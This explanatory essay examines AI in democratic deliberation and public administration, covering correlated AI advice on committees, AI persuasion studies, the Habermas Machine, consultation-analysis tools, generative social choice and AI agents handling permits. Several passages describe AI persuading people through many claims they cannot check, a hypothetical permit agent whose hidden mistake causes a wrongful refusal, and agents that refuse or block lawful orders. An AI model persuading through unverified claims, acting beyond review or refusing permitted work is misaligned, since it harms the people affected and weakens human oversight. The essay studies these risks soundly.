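In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what independent judgements are worth. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of n members (an odd number) finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For nine members who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴, or 0.251. The chances for six, seven, eight and nine are 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010. They add up to 0.733, so the majority is right about 73% of the time. With 101 such members, it would be right about 98% of the time. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single member and is right only 27% of the time.

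Suppose some members adopt the answer of the same AI adviser, while the rest still judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time.

| Members who follow the adviser | Majority right, if the adviser is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the adviser is right 80% of the time | Majority right in the cases the adviser gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 59% |
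| 2 | 71% | 81% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 23% |
| 4 | 62% | 81% | 8% |
| 5 to 9 | 60% | 80% | 0% |

Once five of the nine members follow the adviser, the group is right exactly as often as the adviser, and the vote can no longer correct the adviser's mistakes. Even a unanimous decision then carries no more evidence than one opinion. Following the better adviser still makes the committee more accurate, but the committee gets nearly all of that gain when only two members follow, and it then still corrects 42% of the adviser's mistakes.

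Members of real committees were never fully independent. They read the same staff briefing and often vote as their party tells them, so 73% is too high for a committee without AI. Giving each member a different chatbot would only partly help, because different language models make many of the same mistakes, as they do in casework.

A simple precaution is for members to record a provisional vote before they consult the adviser. If the committee is right 73% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 64% of cases and be right in about 92% of those. In the other 36%, the members know that either they or the adviser is wrong and that the question deserves more time.

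### How far an adviser can move people

Members do not have to accept advice, so an adviser's influence also depends on how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom discuss policy questions in writing with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by about 13.

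AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a conversation partner's claims were false.

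Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A committee that votes on the afternoon of the briefing would vote before the effect had time to fade. However, the AI was instructed to persuade, and the participants were members of the public who had no colleagues or rival advisers to consult. The study therefore shows what an adviser who argues for a position can do, but provides little evidence about the effect of a neutral briefing. A concerned committee could ask for short briefings and have staff check the facts in them.

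Some advice comes from simulations. Barcelona has been building a "digital twin", a computer model of the city, to help with planning. In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino (2023) discusses reports that the model showed almost no improvement in air pollution from the city's superblocks, groups of streets where traffic is limited, partly to reduce air pollution. He points out that people have to give such a system explicit objectives, while human policymakers can leave theirs implicit.

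A system that ranks options needs somebody to decide first how much weight each objective gets, which may both help and hinder a council. Council members can pass a plan without agreeing on an objective. For example, one may support superblocks for cleaner air, another for less noise and a third as part of a deal on housing. If staff set the weights before the debate, they take over part of the members' bargaining.

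### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind published the best-known experiments with AI as a mediator. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free and equal people could reach agreement through argument. The system used a language model that is now very old. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a five-step process in which a group of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

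1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model wrote many candidate "group statements" from these opinions. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
3. The participants ranked the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
4. Each person privately criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised statements in the same way.
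5. The participants ranked the revised statements and then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The predictions in step 2 amount to a simulated election. They let the system discard most of the candidates without asking anyone to read them.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. In one, 75 groups compared a statement from the machine with one by a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random, with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

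Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. It did not rise among people who only read each other's opinions. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the increase may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

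According to an analysis of the texts, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average size, and the revised statements gave them 36%. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics have objected to the machine's purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that it puts too much weight on agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions. Participants also had no say in what they discussed, because a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. According to the summary of Volpe's argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation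 with LLMs* (2026), Habermas himself did not think that discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), object more broadly to treating a political problem as a technical one.

The complaint about privacy is the weakest of these, because people who write alone cannot be shouted down. Voters mark their ballots in private for similar reasons. The complaint about agreement is harder to answer. A council choosing between what shopkeepers and parents want needs to know exactly where they disagree, and a statement both groups can accept may leave that out.

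In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others suggest that a mediator could also write statements such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the next meeting an agenda. That would answer much of the criticism, although the published experiments rewarded statements that participants endorsed and did not test whether a statement of this kind helps anyone decide. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if five people share a false belief about what a policy costs, their group statement may well include it.

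### Sorting consultation responses

Most people who take part in government between elections do so by answering a consultation. The British government holds about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials read some of the responses, list the themes, and then go through every response to mark which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, now drafts the list, the policy team edits and approves it, and Consult then marks the responses.

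Consult saves a lot of time and money. For a review of the water industry that informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat, it grouped more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. If that was their total working time, they had about 1.6 seconds per response and cannot have read them all. *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from the technology department (DSIT), states that officials will stop reviewing every response individually in major consultations.

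The quality of the sorting therefore matters, and evaluators usually measure it with the F1 score. Precision P is the share of the tool's themes that a human reviewer also chose, and recall R is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult marks a response with themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

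Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the AI tool Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. It concluded that Consult's marking agreed more closely with a single reviewer's (average F1 score 0.816) than two reviewers' marking agreed with each other's (0.710).

This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its themes and changed the ones they disagreed with, at a median of 19 seconds per answer. A reviewer's themes therefore differ from Consult's only where she made a change, but they differ from a colleague's where either of them made a change, unless both made the same one. Even a mediocre tool could therefore agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other. Reviewers may also have accepted themes that they would not have thought of themselves.

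The Department for Transport built a similar tool and tested it more strictly. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test, in which people and the tool marked the same answers separately.

| Tool | Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Two reviewers, who both started from the tool's themes | 0.71 |
| Consult | The tool and one reviewer, who started from its themes | 0.82 |
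| CAT | The tool and people working separately | 0.75 |
| CAT | The tool and reviewers who started from its marking | 0.93 |

The two CAT tests used different consultations, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.75 is not due only to whether people saw the tool's answers. Still, 0.75 is the better guide to how often the tool and an independent analyst would agree. It is a respectable figure, since analysts often disagree with each other too. Theme rankings were also fairly stable. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved common themes by half a place on average, and only four of 140 themes moved by more than two places.

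### How a list of themes sets the agenda

The tools are weaker at drawing up the list of themes than at applying it. In the blind test, CAT working alone found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified, or 75%. On one question it found only 57%. It also proposed many themes that the analysts did not have, some of which may have been good. The Department for Transport concluded that staff should spend their time reviewing the themes and reading responses, and that checking how the tool applies the themes can be optional.

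Whoever approves the list of themes exercises agenda control over the minister who reads the results. Suppose 120 of 1,000 people complain about benefit assessments, and every response is read correctly. As a single theme, "unfair assessments" appears in 12% of responses and may come second on the minister's page. If the list splits it into long waits, distant offices and rude assessors, with 40 responses each, each theme appears in only 4% of responses, and a summary of the main themes could omit all three.

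Human analysts have always had this power, and a tool that processes every response may miss less than a tired analyst who samples 200. But a tool can also make one way of dividing up the subject look like a finding. An agency could publish the approved list of themes, along with the themes that officials merged or deleted and the responses that fitted none of them. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in the main test, about 3,200, as "none of the above".

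Counting themes also works badly for some responses. A complaint that 5,000 people copied from a campaign website counts 5,000 times, while a letter from one disability charity pointing out that the proposal contradicts another statute counts once. The charity's letter may still be the most useful response, since a consultation is not a vote. CAT searches separately for rare points, called "golden insights", but an official still has to recognise which of them matter.

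### A list with a guarantee

Nobody can prove that Consult's themes represent the public. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that could be proven to do so. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, normally deals with a fixed list of candidates. In their version, the candidates are all the statements anyone could write on a subject, and the task is to pick a few that represent everybody in proportion.

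Suppose 100 people have described their views and the method has to produce five statements, each for 20 people. It prompts a language model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people would be greatest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

The method guarantees that no group of 20 or more people is ignored. A group counts as ignored if, for some rating θ, all its members would rate some other statement at θ or higher, but each has received a statement they rate below θ. Suppose such a group exists, and consider the first round in which the method sets aside one of its members. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so there was a statement that at least 20 people rated at θ or higher. The method picks the best statement by this standard, so all 20 people it sets aside in that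 round rate their statement at θ or higher. One of them belongs to the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member received a statement they rate below θ.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They drew five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

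The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement, and that it can find the best of all possible statements. No model can do either. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. With an imperfect model, a group may have to be somewhat larger, or its members considerably worse off, before the method is certain to take account of them. To know how strong the guarantee is for its own residents, a public body would have to measure the model's errors on them.

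The sequel also limits the total length of the text instead of the number of statements, and divides that length among views in proportion to how many people hold them. A view held by nine people in ten should fill nine-tenths of the space. A summary that gave each side one paragraph would mislead readers about how many people hold each view.

Even a perfect model does not guarantee small groups a statement. A view that 15% of people share is guaranteed one if there are ten statements but not if there are five, so the official who chooses the number of statements also decides how large a group must be to be guaranteed one.

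### A prediction is not consent

Supporters argue that these methods could let far more people take part. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* begins with the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and the public improved through repeated consultation over 20 years. Few governments can wait that long. Tessler and colleagues think their approach could in theory be extended to groups of hundreds. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the bottleneck, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

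At that point a prediction stands in for the person, and errors can change the outcome. Suppose 48% of a town's 10,000 residents support a plan. A model identifies every supporter correctly but mistakes one opponent in ten for a supporter. It is right about almost 95% of residents, yet it reports a 53% majority in favour. Errors may also affect some people more than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and compares this to giving some voters a confusing ballot.

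A better model would reduce these errors, but the objection about consent would remain, because consent is something a person does. A resident who is asked for her agreement can refuse, change her mind or demand something in return, such as a bus stop. A forecast of her answer doesn't let her do any of these. Forecasts based on people's initial opinions also miss how discussion changes those opinions. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said in 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's.

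One reply is that representative government has never required everyone's consent to each decision. Councillors guess what residents want all the time, usually from less evidence than a model would have, and a consultation gives nobody a veto. This is a good argument for using summaries and predictions to inform a vote, but not for replacing the vote, because residents can remove a councillor who guesses badly.

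The Habermas Machine used predictions appropriately, to choose which statements to show participants, who then ranked and criticised the statements themselves. However, the participants endorsed the wording of a statement, not a policy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some may have endorsed it because they thought the procedure was fair. A council that cited such a statement as public support for closing the street would overstate what the participants had agreed to. It could instead ask them directly whether they support the closure and publish how many said no.

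## AI agents that carry out administrative tasks

An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task over several steps. When café owners apply to the council for permits to put tables outside, for example, a predictive model could rank the applications and a language model could draft the letters, but an official would still have to request missing documents, look up information and send the result. An agent can do all of this itself.

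*Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an article by a working group of government officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a shift from systems that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and the limits but does not direct each step. The officials come from different administrative traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere. They agree that agents could be valuable to governments, and that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe. (These are their own views and not official OECD policy.)

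Agents also do not fit well into the way governments divide work between departments. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends planning for them by workflow, such as issuing permits or assessing eligibility, because these workflows involve several departments.

### One permit application

In a hypothetical case, a café owner applies for a permit to put six tables on the pavement. The city may grant the permit, refuse it or attach conditions, and it has to weigh her trade against the interests of pedestrians and neighbours. An AI agent prepares each application and drafts a decision, an official approves or rejects the draft, and the agent sends the letter. Here the agent drafts a refusal, citing "repeated complaints about noise at the premises".

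| What the agent does | The choice it makes | Can the official see the choice in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the application | Rejects the owner's hand-drawn sketch and asks for a measured plan | No |
| Sets a deadline | Gives her ten days | No |
| Looks up the business | Finds two companies with similar names at the address and picks the older one | No |
| Searches for complaints | Goes back three years and finds four | No |
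| Checks the pavement | Uses the width on the city's map, which differs slightly from her plan | No |
| Weighs the complaints | Treats four as "repeated" | Yes |
| Drafts the outcome | Proposes a refusal and not a permit with an earlier closing time | Yes |
| Sends the letter | E-mails it on a Friday evening, which starts the time limit for an appeal | No, because this comes after approval |

The third choice was wrong. The older company belonged to the previous tenant, and all four complaints were about that tenant's noise. The owner has lost her summer trade as a result, and she may not realise what happened because the letter does not mention the company.

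Caseworkers make choices like these too, usually unobserved. But a caseworker who finds two companies at one address may remember that the café changed hands, or phone to ask. She also gives one applicant ten days and another a month, whereas the agent may give everyone ten days. Its repeated choices then work as rules for every café in the city, although no official has adopted them. The agent is easier to check in one respect, because it can record every search and result, which few caseworkers do.

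### Approval at the end and control along the way

The official who receives the draft can ask whether four complaints justify a refusal, but she would have to repeat the search herself to discover that they concern another business.

Suppose the agent gets each of the eight choices right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. About 7.7% of applications (1 − 0.99⁸) will then contain at least one mistake. If the official catches every mistake in the two choices she can see, the other six still leave mistakes in about 5.9% of applications (1 − 0.99⁶). Even perfect review of the drafts therefore reduces the share of applications with mistakes by only about a quarter. In practice, one mistake often leads to another, and many mistakes don't affect the outcome, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

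Some applications never reach the official. If the owner is on holiday and misses the ten-day deadline, the agent may close her file. Nobody has refused her application, so the official has no draft to approve. An agency that counts only refusals would miss these cases.

The alternative is to control the agent while it works. The city could make it wait for confirmation after every choice, but this would take the official almost as long as handling the application herself, and she would probably start confirming without checking. It makes more sense to have the agent stop when two records conflict, and before it closes a file or does anything else that is hard to undo. One stop at the business register would have prevented the refusal of the café owner's application, and would have required only a short e-mail to her. However, somebody has to foresee which situations call for a stop, or the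 agent has to recognise that it is unsure.

The city can also limit what the agent can do. An agent that can read the registers but not change them cannot corrupt them, even if it makes bad decisions. To catch mistakes that get past both kinds of control, an auditor can take a random sample of applications and check each recorded step against the registers.

### How six German agencies oversee their systems

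Controlling an agent while it works requires people who can follow what it does. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined whether public bodies are organised for this. They interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal), all recruited through a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

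Oversight was well established only where the law required it. Separate specialists handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they had considerable power, including a veto over projects. Project staff consulted them when a project changed, such as when it began to process a new kind of data or moved from a trial to an internal prototype. Once the specialists gave their approval, oversight mostly ended. Only one interviewee mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

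Interviewees often described the relationship between project staff and these specialists as adversarial. A project might go back and forth many times before approval, and some officials reduced their projects' scope before showing them to anyone. Outside the digital units, staff had few digital skills and a heavy workload, so supervising an imperfect tool felt like an added burden.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make three existing problems worse. The first is timing, because an approval covers a system at one moment, while an agent keeps taking new actions. A data protection unit could not examine each action, so much of the daily oversight would have to move to the departments whose work the agent does. The second is skills, because permit officers would need to understand the agent as well as permits. They would also be supervising a tool that may influence their own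 judgement, so Schmitz and colleagues want to keep some central oversight. The third is coordination. In the café case, the agent used records on businesses, complaints and streets, which three different departments might keep, and none would be responsible for the whole process.

Developers should separate the technical controls from those meant for subject experts, and design the experts' controls together with ordinary officials. A permit officer, for example, needs to know that the agent found two companies, but not how many database calls it made. Developers should also expect old systems and paper files, which leave gaps in any record of what an agent did.

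The evidence is limited, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. They interviewed six people from one country, all recruited through a course on AI, and the findings concern the oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are mostly inference. The inference about timing is still convincing, because a one-off approval of the permit agent would not have caught a mistake that depends on which café applies. The problems are not inevitable, since interviewees reported better results where specialists joined the project team from the start or where AI experts from different units formed informal networks.

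### What governments have running

Official statistics give little information about agents in particular. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government, most often for internal processes and public services, but warned of a growing number of pilots with little potential to scale. In the United States, 56 federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Both figures cover all kinds of AI, so a tool that summarises documents counts the same as an agent that pays invoices.

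In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, mentions systems that can carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". It also states that the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies on how fast they adopt the new standards.

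The systems launched so far are more modest. In May the federal government introduced its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and IT support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, gives employees quick access to information. Middle East AI News reported that 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects in June to build their own agents.

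Dubai, which has its own government within the federation, launched 93 agents for human resources, finance and procurement in November. *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that officials forecast the agents will carry out more than 34 million tasks a year for 85 public bodies and save over 812,000 working hours. That is about 86 seconds saved per task, which suggests the tasks are small clerical jobs. Because the work is internal administration, few of the tasks are likely to determine a resident's rights.

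Much of the rest is still only planned. A federal assistant called mira is supposed to coordinate services across departments and process requirements for residents without waiting for them to ask. It will start in March 2027 with a limited group of services, including residency and passport renewals, and the government wants it to cover all services by the end of that year (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). The cabinet approved its full strategy for agents, and a shared platform called FedAI, only in late November 2026. Further targets include training 80,000 federal employees and halving the time government operations take (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

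The April announcement does not explain how the government will count half of its operations. If a service counts once an agent helps staff with it, the Emirates could reach the target without letting agents decide any cases. The four agents launched in May are only a small start toward the target if a service counts only when an agent completes the work. Judging ministers by speed gives them a reason to prefer the looser definition and to leave out stops that would slow an agent down.

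### Too few people to review

A staff shortage can push an agency to adopt AI agents and also leave it with nobody to supervise them. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the people or contract support to do it. He wanted agents to "do the work, and then report back to us". According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he also said that agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only in an agency that has analysed its networks, manages its risks well and monitors its tools continuously.

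Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, said at the same event that he favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens.

Rojas's conditions make sense for network security, where much of the danger comes from what an agent can access. They would not have helped the café owner, because the permit agent needed to read the registers and send letters to do its job, and it made its mistake using only those privileges. Phogat's position has a different weakness, because requiring a person to review everything does not ensure that someone is available to do it.

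An agency with few reviewers can choose which of an agent's decisions they check. Suppose it handles 40,000 permit applications a year, and the agent proposes to refuse 4,000 of them. Spending 20 minutes on each proposed refusal and on each of a random 2% of the other 36,000 applications would take about 1,570 hours, roughly one person's working year. Reviewing every application in the same time would leave less than two and a half minutes for each. Concentrating on refusals protects applicants better than it protects neighbours, who would have to live with most of the permits that the agent should not have granted. The agency should at least be open about this choice.

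### Officials who delay, object or refuse

Review by officials also protects against improper orders from superiors. A mayor who wants to deny permits to café owners who supported her opponent needs permit officers to process the applications. Any of these officers can ask for the order in writing, consult a lawyer, work slowly, refuse or tell a newspaper.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) distinguish two purposes of a bureaucracy. One is legitimacy, by which they mean faithfully carrying out the elected legislature's decisions. Weber's ideal official serves this purpose by executing an order as if it matched his own convictions. The other is stewardship, which means preserving long-term stability for the public and the state. Stewardship depends partly on differences among officials, a point they take from the political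 theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement each other. Some will question an instruction that the rest would accept.

Agents can weaken this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation an order needs. Suppose each of twelve permit officers has a 10% chance of refusing the mayor's order or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If an agent handles the permits and one administrator writes its instructions, the chance falls to 10%. Schmitz and Bryson warn that replacing people with agents could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist "even 'legitimate' bouts of policy extremism". They are concerned with whether enough people remain, with enough freedom and enough differences between them. They do not treat agents as a set of identical officials, because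 agents cannot be counted like staff.

Human resistance is less reliable than the 72% figure suggests. Officials in one office share a boss and a fear of losing their jobs, so they may all stay silent. Lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, but the government went ahead. The acting head of the US humanities endowment told the two men cancelling its grants that some of the cancellations had no justification, but they overruled him. Schmitz and Bryson themselves note that a strong bureaucracy may help a new government with evil aims change a state's course quickly. Still, even an unreliable check has some value, and an agency can lose it without anyone deciding to.

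### Should agents refuse unlawful orders?

Some legal scholars have proposed building agents that refuse unlawful instructions. If a mayor told such an agent to reject everyone on a list of her opponents, it would decline and record the request. Unlike a human official, it would have no career to protect, and every copy of it would refuse, so the mayor could not find a more compliant one in another office.

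The proposal works best for orders that are plainly unlawful, such as an instruction to forge a document or ignore a court's ruling, but many orders are less clear. Judges disagreed about whether the Australian tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich was a decision, and an agent would have had no better way to settle the question. An agent that misreads a statute could block a lawful programme everywhere at once, while a mistaken official blocks only her own cases. The mayor could also get around the agent by splitting up the task. She might have one agent collect the addresses of certain cafés and another apply a strict new noise rule to those addresses, and neither would have information about the whole task.

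Whether an AI agent refuses an order also depends on who controls its configuration. Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, because responsibility in a bureaucracy relies on people's lasting aversion to losing their liberty, income or status. A developer or operator can alter or delete whatever makes a system respond to incentives, including any disposition to refuse. A mayor who controls the agent's configuration could have that disposition removed. If only the supplier can change it, a private company has gained a say in which orders a city can carry out.

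A more basic objection is that resistance by officials can also thwart elected governments. Suppose residents vote for a council that promised more café tables, but unelected permit officers who dislike the noise keep asking applicants for one more document. The same delays would be admirable against the corrupt mayor, but here an agent that simply processed the applications would serve the voters better. Whether people welcome or fear such an agent will therefore depend on whether they worry more about obstruction or abuse of power.

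Schmitz and Bryson accept that changes that help a bureaucracy carry out new policies quickly can also make it less stable. They think this trade-off seldom forces a choice in practice, since most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. Their framework requires that clear lines of accountability lead to people, that those people be able to verify that a system works correctly, and that an agency introduce AI only where it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship. They see AI as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an institution, which give it strength but do not set its direction.

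The last of the three requirements is the hardest to apply. An agency can measure how quickly it issues permits, but it has no comparable measure of how well its staff would resist an unlawful order, so a loss of that resistance is easy to overlook. The second requirement is also more demanding for agents than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that people can verify a system from its inputs and outputs without understanding its inner workings, and give the example of software that highlights disputed points in two documents. The café owner's refusal also looked correct from its inputs and outputs until someone checked which company the agent had picked.

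Their view of AI as muscle also counts against giving agents a broad power to refuse, since that would let them help choose the institution's direction. It is easier to defend an agent that would refuse plainly unlawful instructions, pass doubtful ones to an official outside the mayor's chain of command, and carry out lawful policies even if its developers or the permit officers dislike them. The city could also require a second official to countersign every change to the agent's instructions. In the example, this would raise the chance that somebody objects from 10% to 19%, provided the mayor does not pick both officials.
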